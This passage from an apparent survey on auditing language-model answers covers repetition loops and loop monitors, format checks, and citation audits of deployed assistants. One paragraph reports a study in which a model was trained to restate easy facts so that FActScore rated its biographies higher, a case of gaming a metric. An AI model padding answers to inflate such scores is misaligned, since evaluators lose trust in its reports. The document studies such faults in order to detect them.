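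Sampling 20 responses per problem adds little precision at temperature zero, because greedy decoding gives nearly the same response each time. The precision of these rates depends on the number of different problems, which is about 60, so the 30% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The difference between 30% and 4% is still too large to be due to chance.

Pipis and colleagues argue that small models loop because they have learned their teacher's reasoning imperfectly. Suppose that in the training data the right next step has a probability of 70% and restating a known fact has 30%. If the model cannot distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so greedy decoding picks it, and picks it again when the same situation recurs. A higher temperature can break the loop by chance, but the model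 still has not learned the right step. This agrees with the finding that the smaller models still wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperature. The argument is convincing for the artificial puzzles they tested it on, and they acknowledge that real models are more complicated.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, explain why a loop that has started may never stop. Suppose a model has repeated a ten-token line so often that it gives each next token of the line a probability of 0.99. The chance of another full copy is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so if the probabilities stayed there, the loop would last about nine more copies on average. But many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. The loop's next token reaches that threshold by itself, so it is the only choice at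 every step, and the text ends only when it reaches the maximum output length. In their tests on eleven open-weight models, 71 to 100% of repeated passages had locked in this way under top-p sampling, and none had under plain sampling. The sampling settings in a response record can therefore help explain a loop.

### Numerical loops and statement loops

For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems intended to provoke loops. The problems include long division to hundreds of digits, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

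| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not reasoning) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (reasoning) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. On the 2025 AIME problems, the same models looped 0 to 10% of the time, so the table is weak evidence of how often loops occur in ordinary use.

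Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But the figures from Duan and colleagues suggest that the effect of size depends on the type of loop. From the 8- to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, statement loops became rarer and numerical loops more common, and the two changes nearly cancel out in the total.

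Numerical loops are also the easiest to confuse with correct work. The first 500 decimal digits of 1/7 are 142857 repeated 83 times, followed by 14. If each digit is a token, sequences of 30 tokens recur nearly 80 times, so the rule used by Pipis and colleagues would report a loop in a correct answer. Duan and colleagues capped the required precision at 500 digits to tell long calculations from endless ones. An auditor can make the same distinction by comparing the number of digits in the answer with the number the user asked for.

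In statement loops, the meaning starts to repeat before the wording does. The researchers sorted sentences into 200 groups by the model's internal state while it wrote them. Before any sentence recurred word for word, the model was already cycling through the same few groups, wording the sentences differently each time. A response record doesn't contain internal states, and some records also omit the reasoning text. When the reasoning text is missing, an auditor may see only an empty or unfinished answer that reached its token limit.

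### Finding a loop and predicting one

De Negri and colleagues show that a monitor can be nearly perfect at detecting whether a finished text contains a loop, yet useless for warning of one before it begins. Detection is all an auditor needs, but an operator who wants to save the answer needs the earlier warning.

The researchers collected responses from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ten for each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people reviewed the test responses that had reached the limit. On the main test prompts, 3 to 9% of responses looped, depending on the model. The researchers set most monitors to raise false alarms on about 5% of healthy responses and recorded when the first alarm came. For whole responses, they measured AUROC, the chance that a looping response scores higher than a healthy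 one.

| Monitor | AUROC | First alarm before the loop: Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.88–0.90 | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Has the response reached the limit? | 0.999 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of recent n-grams that are repeats | 0.98–1.00 | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Simple classifier of internal activations | 0.99–1.00 | 66% | 59% | 26% |

The percentages cover only looping responses on which the monitor raised an alarm. Random alarms have a high AUROC because of response length. Each response gets the highest score of any of its tokens, so with random scores, a response of 4,096 tokens would score higher than one of 500 tokens 89% of the time.

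The limit rule does well partly because the study counted a response as looping only if the loop lasted until the limit, so every response that ended by itself counted as healthy. The rule could still have failed if many healthy responses had been cut off, but people confirmed loops in 1,001 of the 1,024 cut-off responses they reviewed.

The n-gram counts could hardly detect a loop before it started, because the study counts a loop as starting with the first copy of the repeated text, and nothing repeats until the second copy. The activation classifier found some earlier sign in two of the models. But on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training, only 20% of its first alarms for Llama came before the loop.

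Duan and colleagues also tried to predict statement loops from internal activations. A classifier gives each sentence i a score x, and a running total accumulates the evidence:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r),

where r is the average score in normal text. One odd sentence has little effect, but a series of suspicious ones pushes the total up, and the system raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. It predicted 64 to 76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead, with false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal responses.

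That false-alarm rate is too high for most uses. The tests had about equal numbers of looping and normal responses. If only 30 of 1,000 responses looped, a system that caught 74% of loops and flagged 24% of normal responses would raise 22 correct alarms and 233 false ones.

### A simple audit in practice

In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer in Nepali written with Latin letters. They used a script to audit 1,000 outputs from each run. They also used it on the 1,000 reference answers to measure how often the checks flag text that should be acceptable.

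| Fault | The script flags an output if | Reference answers | Trained models, per run | Untrained models, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | At least 15% of its words are on a list of 111 common English words | 0 of 922 | 0–2 | 543–923 |
| Copying | Its first line has at least three words and repeats a line of the prompt | 10 of 1,000 | 4–20 | 1–135 |
| Loop | It has at least three lines, and at least half repeat earlier ones | 1 of 181 | 0–2 | 0–110 |

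The references also contained ten copied lines, so finding ten in 1,000 outputs does not look like a fault. The researchers separately counted empty outputs, which none of the other checks would have flagged, and found that one untrained model produced 91 of them.

Only 181 references were long enough for the audit's loop check, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. The check would also miss a loop within a single line. The researchers point out that they had screened the word list against the same references, which makes the zero for English less reassuring. The references come from a translation of Stanford's Alpaca collection, whose answers were written by a language model rather than by people. All the models ran with a mild penalty on repeated tokens and would probably have looped more without it.

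### Format checks in order

Many programs ask a model for JSON, a text format for data with named fields. A schema lists the fields and the type of value that each may hold. Suppose the library's website asks for a record with the opening time, the closing time, the borrowing limit and a note of at most 20 words. An auditor can check the result in this order:

| Check | What the auditor asks | Example of a failure |
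|---|---|---|
| Reason for stopping | Did the model end the answer itself? | The model reached the output limit |
| Truncation | Does the text break off? | `{"opens": "09:00", "clo` |
| Parsing | Can a program read it as JSON? | `{"opens": "09:00" "closes": "17:00"}`, with a comma missing |
| Schema validation | Does each value have the right type? | `"max_items": "four"`, where the schema requires a number |
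| Required fields | Is every necessary field present? | There is no closing time |
| Length | Is each part within its limit? | The note has 35 words |

The order of the checks matters because early failures cause later ones. A truncated record will not parse, so an auditor who began with parsing would report a syntax error when the answer had reached its length limit. The recorded stop reason can also be normal when the saved text is incomplete, for example if the database cuts long entries.

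An answer without a detected loop may still be unfinished. Lazaridis and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B 400 prompts chosen for research on loops. Only 95 responses ended on their own, and a checker flagged 181 as loops, so at least 124 reached the length limit without a detected loop. Further training removed every detected loop, but 113 of the 181 responses still reached the limit. Because reaching the limit often did not mean a loop in this model, though it nearly always did in De Negri and colleagues' models, an auditor should report loops and unfinished answers separately.

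Parsing can hide repetition. In one of the tests by Xu, Wu and colleagues, models had to extract names and other details into JSON, and loops appeared as duplicated fields. Many JSON parsers accept a duplicated field and silently keep only the last value, so the auditor should check the raw text for repeats before parsing it.

An answer with nothing in it can pass schema validation. Fields in a JSON schema are usually optional unless marked as required, so an empty record, `{}`, can be valid. An answer with no claims can pass the strict rule in the same way.

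Simple searches and counts can check some other format instructions, such as the 24-hour clock and the five-sentence limit, but they can give wrong results. A search for "pm" would miss "5 in the afternoon", and a program that counts sentences might split one in two at "9 a.m."

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, ran surface checks on 477,240 outputs from six models. The prompts asked for the final answer inside a box, a marker that lets a scoring program find it. A program could read a boxed answer in 445,180 of the outputs, or 93%. The share was above 99.9% for GPT-5.4 and 87% for Gemini 3 Flash. These checks do not explain the missing boxes, though truncation may have caused some of them. Only 62 outputs opened with the boxed answer and then continued.

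The same audit found 176 near-copies of the question. A copy had to be similar in length to the question, and each had to contain at least 80% of the other's distinct four-word sequences. This rule doesn't detect paraphrases, so the total number of restated questions may be higher.

### Valid form and wrong content

Constrained generation prevents most syntax errors. At each step, the software allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid record, so the model cannot leave out a comma or write "four" where the schema requires a number. The result can still fail to parse if the output limit cuts it off.

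A grammar also does not stop a model from looping on a valid record, as Chen and Wang note. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on 21% of prompts for structured output and on none of the prompts for prose. Llama 3.1 8B looped on 16% and 7%, respectively. A schema can limit the number of entries in a list. It can also require all entries to be different, which would stop exact repeats but not reworded ones.

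The DRY sampler, a common remedy, penalizes tokens that would extend a repeat of earlier text, and the penalty grows with the length of the repeat. To protect formatting, it restarts its count of repeated tokens at line breaks, colons and quotation marks. JSON contains so many of these that the count rarely gets high enough to break a loop. In Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between such marks. Adding a penalty based on how many times a passage had recurred reduced the number of structured outputs that looped until they reached the limit from 150 out of 1,800 to none.

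A correctly formatted record can still be false. The record `{"opens": "09:00", "closes": "17:00", "max_items": 6}` parses and has the right types, but the library's limit is four items. Constrained generation would allow either 6 or 4, because both are numbers.

Forcing a model to use a set format can make its answers less accurate. Lei and colleagues started four models' answers with "The answer is" and an open box for the model to fill in. On open-ended mathematics problems, average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Only 458 of the 8,000 boxes were empty, unclosed or unreadable, too few to explain the drop. Qwen3-4B filled every box with a readable answer but was right only 18.6% of the time.

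The comparison is not exact, because the two conditions used different samples and, for some models, different output limits or versions. The scoring also counted only the first box, even when the model corrected itself later. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a fall as large as 51 points. The models had to give an answer before writing out any working, and a format check would have passed most of the wrong answers.

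## Audits of answers from deployed systems

Most of the experiments in earlier sections used questions and documents that researchers had prepared. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini search the web themselves and add links to their answers that an auditor can follow. Some of the audits below cover real conversations. In the rest, researchers send their own questions to a public product, or give a model search tools and ask it for a report with citations.

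### Four questions about a citation

Suppose an assistant writes "Visitors may borrow up to four items" and links to a page on the library's website. An auditor can ask four questions about the link.

| Question | How to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look for it in a catalogue or web archive | The library never had a page at that address |
| Does it open? | Request the page | The library has deleted the page |
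| Is it on the subject? | Read enough to see what it covers | The page is about the library's café |
| Does it support the claim? | Compare the claim with the text | The page is about borrowing but gives a limit of six items |

A program can usually answer the first two questions. The last two need a reader, usually a judge model. A user who clicks the link and sees a page about borrowing may well check no further, so a failure on the last question is the easiest to miss.

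### Links that do not open

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten models' answers to research questions. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links returned an error or failed to connect. The researchers looked up the failed links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy, since the page must once have existed, and hallucinated if it didn't. Hallucinated links made up 3.0% of all links from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent.

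*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) found a much lower rate of invented links in ordinary use, 1–2%. The researchers recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested copies of their own data under European privacy law and donated them. The donated data contain 171,264 conversations, most of them with ChatGPT.

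Some of the difference comes from how the two studies counted links. Amani and colleagues called a link invented only if the server reported that the page did not exist and the archive had no copy. They put timeouts and server errors in a separate "unknown" category, which held 8 to 10% of the links from search results. Rao and colleagues counted timeouts and most server errors as failures, and as hallucinations if the archive had no copy. When they opened 600 links with unclear responses in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked only automated visitors, so some of the links they counted as hallucinations may work.

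Both tests can also misclassify real pages as invented, because the archive is incomplete. Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but real pages missing from the archive push the rates up. In the donated conversations, 3,190 of the 3,277 ChatGPT links that failed the test came from the search tool's own results. A search engine presumably found a page at each of those addresses, so most were probably real pages that later disappeared.

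Models seem to invent some links. In Rao and colleagues' test, four OpenAI models gave about 109 broken links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. It had copies of about two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research agent. Gaps in the archive would affect all five systems, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Counting links to one website differently can more than triple a measured failure rate. In a second set of 168,021 links, 18% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which limits automated visits. Rao and colleagues checked some of the Reddit links by hand and counted all of them as working, which gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as broken would have given 26.7%.

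Official catalogues make it easier to check whether a cited source exists. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open-weight models unsolved biomedical questions and tools for searching ten databases, then looked up every article or trial number the models cited. The first count of invented numbers was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary refusals by the databases as missing records. The corrected count was about 35 of 4,863 numbers, or 0.7%.

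### Working links that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its links. The researchers then tested whether each link worked, and judge models assessed whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for six of the models:

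| Model | Link works | On the subject | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Support ranged from 24% to 77%, so a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence.

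The support figures are probably too low, for three reasons. The judge gave no credit to a sentence when it was uncertain whether the page supported it. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences without links, although it may have been a source for only the last one. The judge also compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that takes opening hours from one page and a borrowing limit from another can fail against both, even though the two pages together support all of it.

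The judge of relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues do not state a limit for the judge of support. If it had the same limit, it would have counted any fact that appeared only further down the page as absent.

To calibrate the judge, people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it. The number of reports may also be small. The researchers describe 130 questions, but some of the published success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions and fit 30 exactly. Pixtral Large produced a report with citations 16.7% of the time, which would be only five reports if there were 30 questions.

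### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of times a model could use its tools. Support for GPT-5.4's sentences fell from 78.6% with a limit of two uses to 45.9% with a limit of ten and 16.7% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with a limit of two to 57.9% with a limit of 150. The paper describes the average fall as 42%, but it is 42 percentage points, which is a larger fall in relative terms. Links remained relevant more than 92% of the time at every limit.

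The researchers conclude that too much information makes models worse at combining facts. The result could also come from judging each sentence against one page at a time. A model given more pages can write more sentences that draw on several of them, and those sentences score lower under this method. Judging each sentence against all its cited pages together would separate the two explanations.

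The starting rates are also uncertain, since 78.6% could come from as few as 14 sentence–link pairs and 80.0% from as few as five. But support also fell for both models between ten and 150 uses (from 74.4% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6), which suggests the decline is real, whatever its cause.

### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

Jeong also checked whether the cited papers that existed supported the claims. In one case, a model wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a real article number, but that number belongs to an eye-medicine study that doesn't mention vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, so checking only whether the claim was true would have missed the wrong citation.

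A judge model read the title and abstract of each of 4,649 real citations. It rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partially supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. Jeong calls the last group "wrong-paper" citations. With a judge from a different company, the wrong-paper rate was 10.6%. In a sample of 149 judged on the full text instead of the abstract, it was 16.1%, so using abstracts does not seem to have inflated the rate.

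The human evidence is weaker. People without medical expertise checked a sample and flagged fewer citations than the judges did, and their chance-corrected agreement with the two judges was only 0.29 and 0.51. Jeong therefore treats 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge and still needs expert review.

The benchmark's own reference answers, which a language model wrote, had a worse problem. Nearly all the article numbers they cited were real, but in a sample of about 360 citations, about 74% did not support the claim. Jeong therefore did not use the reference answers as an answer key. Doing so would have rewarded models for copying wrong citations.

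### Overstated claims about videos

Checking a citation takes longer when the source is a video, because a user may have to watch all of it. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) put 2,100 medical, economic and general questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to support its claims with YouTube videos. They collected 11,943 claims that each cited a single video. Three judge models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

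Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast labeled 4 to 7% of the claims unsupported, depending on the subject, and GPT-5.2 labeled 12 to 19%. Most of the difference comes from claims labeled overstated, which exaggerate the certainty or scope of what the video conveys. On general questions, the published shares imply that GPT-5.2 labeled about 11% of all claims overstated and Gemini 3 Flash about 0.4%.

This is the most direct evidence on stated confidence in these audits, but it does not establish how often Gemini overstates its sources. One human annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, so GPT-5.2 may be too strict. But the other two judges may be too lenient, like the checker described earlier that treated hedged and firm statements as equivalent. The category also combines certainty with scope, so the results do not show which of the two Gemini exaggerates more often.

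Some claims that looked unsupported in the text were supported by what appeared on screen. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for 997 claims, about half of which it had rejected on the text alone. The number of supported claims rose by about 125, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the text-only rejections were wrong.

### Claims that no source supports

An audit that starts from the links never examines claims without one. Amani and colleagues started from the claims instead. For donated answers that had used a web search, a language model split the text into single claims, and a judge model compared each claim with the pages in this order:

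1. The pages linked immediately after the claim.
2. Other pages cited in the same answer.
3. Pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite.

A claim counted as ungrounded if no page supported it. The comparison also covered answers from the companies' models to a fixed set of prompts. Across both sets of answers, the nearest links supported 30 to 46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited pages supported another 14 to 53%. At least 15 to 20% of claims were ungrounded.

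An uncited page can support an answer even if the model didn't use that page, since the model may have learned the fact in training. How often support comes from uncited pages also depends on how many links a product shows. Grok's search returned about 41 pages per donated answer, and the answers cited fewer than one on average, so any support was likely to come from an uncited page.

A claim marked ungrounded can still be true. It may be common knowledge, a correct calculation from figures on the page, or a repetition of something the user said, which no web page would contain. The researchers also downloaded the pages after the conversations, and by then a page could have changed or disappeared. The judge may also have overlooked the evidence.

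Ungrounded claims were less accurate on average. A model with web search rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's ungrounded claims at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for its claims that the nearest links supported. The gap was only 0.25 points for DeepSeek, and the margins of error overlapped for Claude. Ungrounded claims are therefore worth checking further, but they may still be true.

Amani and colleagues report that the judge's verdicts on support matched human verdicts 93% of the time, based on only 30 examples. Three of the researchers labelled these examples and agreed with one another 78% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.17. These two agreement figures imply that about 85% of the labels were the same, presumably "supported". A judge that approved every claim would then have matched the majority label on about nine in ten examples, so the 93% is little evidence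 that the judge can recognize an unsupported claim.

The study also used a different judge model for each platform, so that no company received conversations from a rival's product. This protected the donors, but it means differences between platforms may come from the judges.

### Tracing an error to one agent

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. One searches, another writes notes on the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding where the error in an unsupported sentence came from. The method starts with the agent that wrote the sentence and compares the sentence with everything that agent received. If the agent introduced an error, the trace stops there. If the agent passed on its input faithfully, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the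 input, and continues until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

They distinguish four types of error, shown here with the claim that parking at the library is free:

- **Hallucination:** nothing the agent received fully supports the claim.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the agent's notes contain the claim but give no source for it.
- **Uncited output:** the notes name a source, but the agent leaves it out.
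- **Insufficient citations:** the claim depends on two sources, and the agent cites only one.

The researchers applied this to three open-source systems on 20 benchmark questions. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had an adequate one in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator, and most of those concerned citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it.

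The orchestrator's share is large partly because the search works backwards. If the note-writing agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the link beside it, the search finds the missing link first and stops, so the invented figure is never counted. When the researchers tested AI-Q's agents separately, the note-writing agent made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. Someone repairing the system would need both sets of results, since fixing the orchestrator could expose errors made earlier.

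The method's verdicts matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. That level of agreement seems good enough to show which types of error are common, but an individual verdict could easily be wrong. The method also needs every agent's inputs and outputs, so a response record for a multi-agent system should include them.

### News answers judged by journalists

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest audits of public assistants, organized by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

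The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. It found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the average for the other three was about 35%. The full report by the EBU and BBC attributes much of the gap to sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for every other assistant.

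ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers with problems rises to 81% when minor problems are counted along with significant ones. It also mentions answers that presented opinion or satire as fact, which is a fault of stated confidence as well as accuracy.

The journalists could recognize missing context and misrepresented reporting that a judge model might overlook. But their employers have an interest in the result, since assistants compete with news sites for readers and the broadcasters are pressing regulators to act. The individual errors are still real, but it would be useful for people without such an interest to repeat the audit.

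The figures may also be out of date. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study in February 2025 to 37% in the comparable part of the later review. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by DW, one of the participating broadcasters, mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still relied on the October 2025 results in July 2026.

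People have faced consequences for submitting faulty references. Rao and colleagues mention a paper withdrawn from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after reviewers identified AI-generated references. They also cite *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone can expose an invented case by searching for it, but that search would not show whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for.

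### Why the rates differ so much

Failure rates in these audits range from below 1% to above 90%, largely because the audits count different things. Suppose an answer makes ten claims that need a citation, and eight of them have one link each. All eight links open, but five of the pages fully support their claims, two support them in part, and one is about something else.

None of the links are broken. Jeong's rule counts only the claim whose linked page gives no support, so 1 of the 8 linked claims fails (12.5%). Onweller and colleagues' rule would probably also reject the two partially supported claims, so 3 of the 8 would fail (37.5%). Hirsch and colleagues also count the two claims without links, so 5 of all 10 claims fail (50%). A journalist who considered any of these faults significant would fail the whole answer.

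| Audit | Unit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Links | The link returns an error or does not connect | 5–18% |
| Jeong | Citations of real records | The title and abstract do not support the claim even in part | 11–16% |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Claims citing one video | The video's text does not support the claim | 4–19% |
| Amani and colleagues | All claims in an answer | No cited page or search result supports the claim | 15–20% or more |
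| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence–link pairs | The page does not support the facts, or the judge is uncertain | 23–76% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | The sentence's citations are missing or do not support it | 41–93% |
| EBU | Whole answers | The answer has at least one significant issue | 45% |

Counting partial support as a failure would raise the failure rate in Jeong's results from 15.9% to 62.6%, well inside Onweller and colleagues' range.

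The EBU's 45% could also reflect a low fault rate per claim. If every answer made ten claims and faults occurred independently, a fault rate of about 6% per claim would leave 45% of answers with at least one fault. This comparison is rough because the journalists also assessed context and sourcing, which do not belong to a single claim.

The systems and questions differ too, and these rates aren't corrected for the judges' errors in the way described earlier. An auditor therefore can't use the table to conclude that news answers are worse than medical ones, or that one company's model is better than another's. Comparisons within one audit are safer if the same judge assessed every model.

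### Drift and loops in ordinary use

None of these audits measured context drift or loops. Most examine answers to single questions, which have no earlier turns to drift from. They also focus on sources, so a looping answer might appear only as a missing report or a long list of similar claims.

The donated conversations could fill part of this gap. They contain about 845,000 turns, an average of five per conversation, and include both the users' messages and the model's replies. Researchers could list the instructions in each conversation, check whether later answers followed them, and run simple repetition checks on every reply. Because the conversations are private, Amani and colleagues will not release them and plan to delete them within three years of finishing the study.

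## Trials of joint checks and of repair after an audit

Most studies of finished answers test one kind of check. When an auditor runs all four checks on the same answer, one can distort the result of another. For example, deleting the repeated sentence from the library answer brings it within the user's five-sentence limit but lowers the share of supported sentences.

### The completed record

This is the finished audit of that answer, with an invented checker and an invented reviewer, R. Lind.

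| Claim | Verdict | Evidence passage | Stated confidence | Instruction broken | Repeated? | Checker version | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reading room opens at 9:00 on weekdays | Supported | "Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 17:00" | Unhedged | None | No | 2.1 | None |
| Visitors may borrow up to six items | Contradicted | "up to four items" | Unhedged | None | No | 2.1 | None |
| Parking at the library is free | Without evidence | None | Unhedged | None | No | 2.1 | Lind agreed |
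| Visitors certainly want evening opening | Without evidence | "suggests evening opening might be popular" | "Certainly": too strong | None | No | 2.1, which gave "supported" | Lind changed the verdict |
| The reading room closes at 5 pm | Supported | "9:00 to 17:00" | Unhedged | 24-hour clock | Yes, once | 2.1 | None |
| Whole answer | Fails the strict rule | | | At most five sentences | | 2.1 | Lind |

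The last row is for the sentence limit, which doesn't belong to any single claim. The record keeps both verdicts on the survey claim because the auditor needs such disagreements to estimate the checker's error rates. It also keeps the version number because a new judge model has different error rates.

The survey claim fails as written because "Visitors want evening opening" goes beyond the survey even without the word "certainly". Lind could have been more generous by scoring the claim's core and its qualifiers separately, as the checker built by Liu and colleagues does. The claim would earn half credit if that checker stored "certainly" as a qualifier and marked only that word as wrong.

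### Format and duplicates first

The auditor should check format and repetition before judging support. Both checks take almost no effort. An answer cut off at the output limit may end in half a claim, and a repeated sentence can dominate the support score. If the model had written "It closes at 5 pm" 41 times, the notice would support 42 of 45 sentences, or 93%.

Identical words can make different claims, though. If a sentence about the library's café came between the two repeats, the second "It" could mean the café. The auditor can flag repeated text at the start, but should restore the context of each claim before merging any.

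Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how much repetition can inflate a score. They trained a small Mistral model to write biographies that kept restating easy facts. FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, rated 78.0% of the claims in these biographies as supported, compared with 54.0% in the model's normal biographies. The researchers then added a filter that drops obvious claims, such as that someone is a person, and keeps the most informative set in which no claim implies another. With the filter, the repetitive biographies' score fell to 21.9%, while the normal biographies' score fell only to 49.6%.

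The effect is much smaller in ordinary text. When Wanner and colleagues applied the same filter to biographies that nobody had tried to inflate, most scores changed by less than two per cent. Duplicates therefore matter most when an answer loops or when developers train a model to raise the score.

### What a total score hides

Each row below makes one change to the library answer and recalculates the share of sentences that the notice supports.

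| Change | Supported |
|---|---|
| None | 3/6, or 0.50 |
| Delete the repeated sentence | 2/5, or 0.40 |
| Write "17:00" for "5 pm" both times | 3/6, or 0.50 |
| Delete "Parking is free" | 3/5, or 0.60 |
| Repeat the closing time twice more | 5/8, or 0.63 |
| Change "six items" to "four items" | 4/6, or 0.67 |

Adding two more repeats raises the score more than removing an invented statement does, and correcting the time format does not change it. Someone who saw only the score of 0.50 could not tell whether the answer needed a new fact, a deletion or a different time format.

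A paragraph can get a perfect score for factual support and still mislead readers. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes one that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, one in American football and the other a swimmer, as if they were the same person. Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%.

### VERITYGATE: four checks on declared facts

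Some systems compute a result with ordinary software and use a language model only to explain it. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested a checker for this arrangement. A program chose the best one to three credit cards for a household's spending, and a language model explained the choice. The model had to return each claim as a small record containing the sentence, the type of claim, and lists of the evidence, names and numbers it used. Four "gates" then compared those lists with the program's output, without using a language model:

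| Gate | A claim passes if | How a claim about the library could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence identifiers | Every piece of evidence it cites exists | It cites a fourth sentence of the notice, which has three |
| Entities | Every name it declares is on the allowed list | It declares "café" |
| Numbers | Every number it declares exactly matches an allowed one | It declares "6" |
| Claim type | It cites the kind of evidence that its type requires | It gives a borrowing limit but cites the opening hours |

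Gupta ran 150 cases with each of three models. Before any repair, the gates rejected 80.3% of claims from GPT-4o mini, 59.9% from Llama 3.3 70B and 47.9% from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates do not measure how often the models made things up. Almost all of Sonnet's rejected claims failed only the claim-type gate, usually because they cited real evidence of the wrong kind. The prompt did not tell the models which kind of evidence each type of claim needed. GPT-4o mini also made 388 number errors, but some were differences of format, such as 2400.0 for 2400.00.

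For the repair, the system sent the model up to ten error messages stating the broken rules and asked it for a corrected list of claims.

| Model | Claims that passed: before | After repair | Verified claims per explanation: before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

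For Llama and Sonnet, a larger share of claims passed after repair, but the number of verified claims per explanation dropped. Both drops were statistically significant, while Llama's gain in pass rate could be due to chance. A second repair of Sonnet's claims brought no clear gain.

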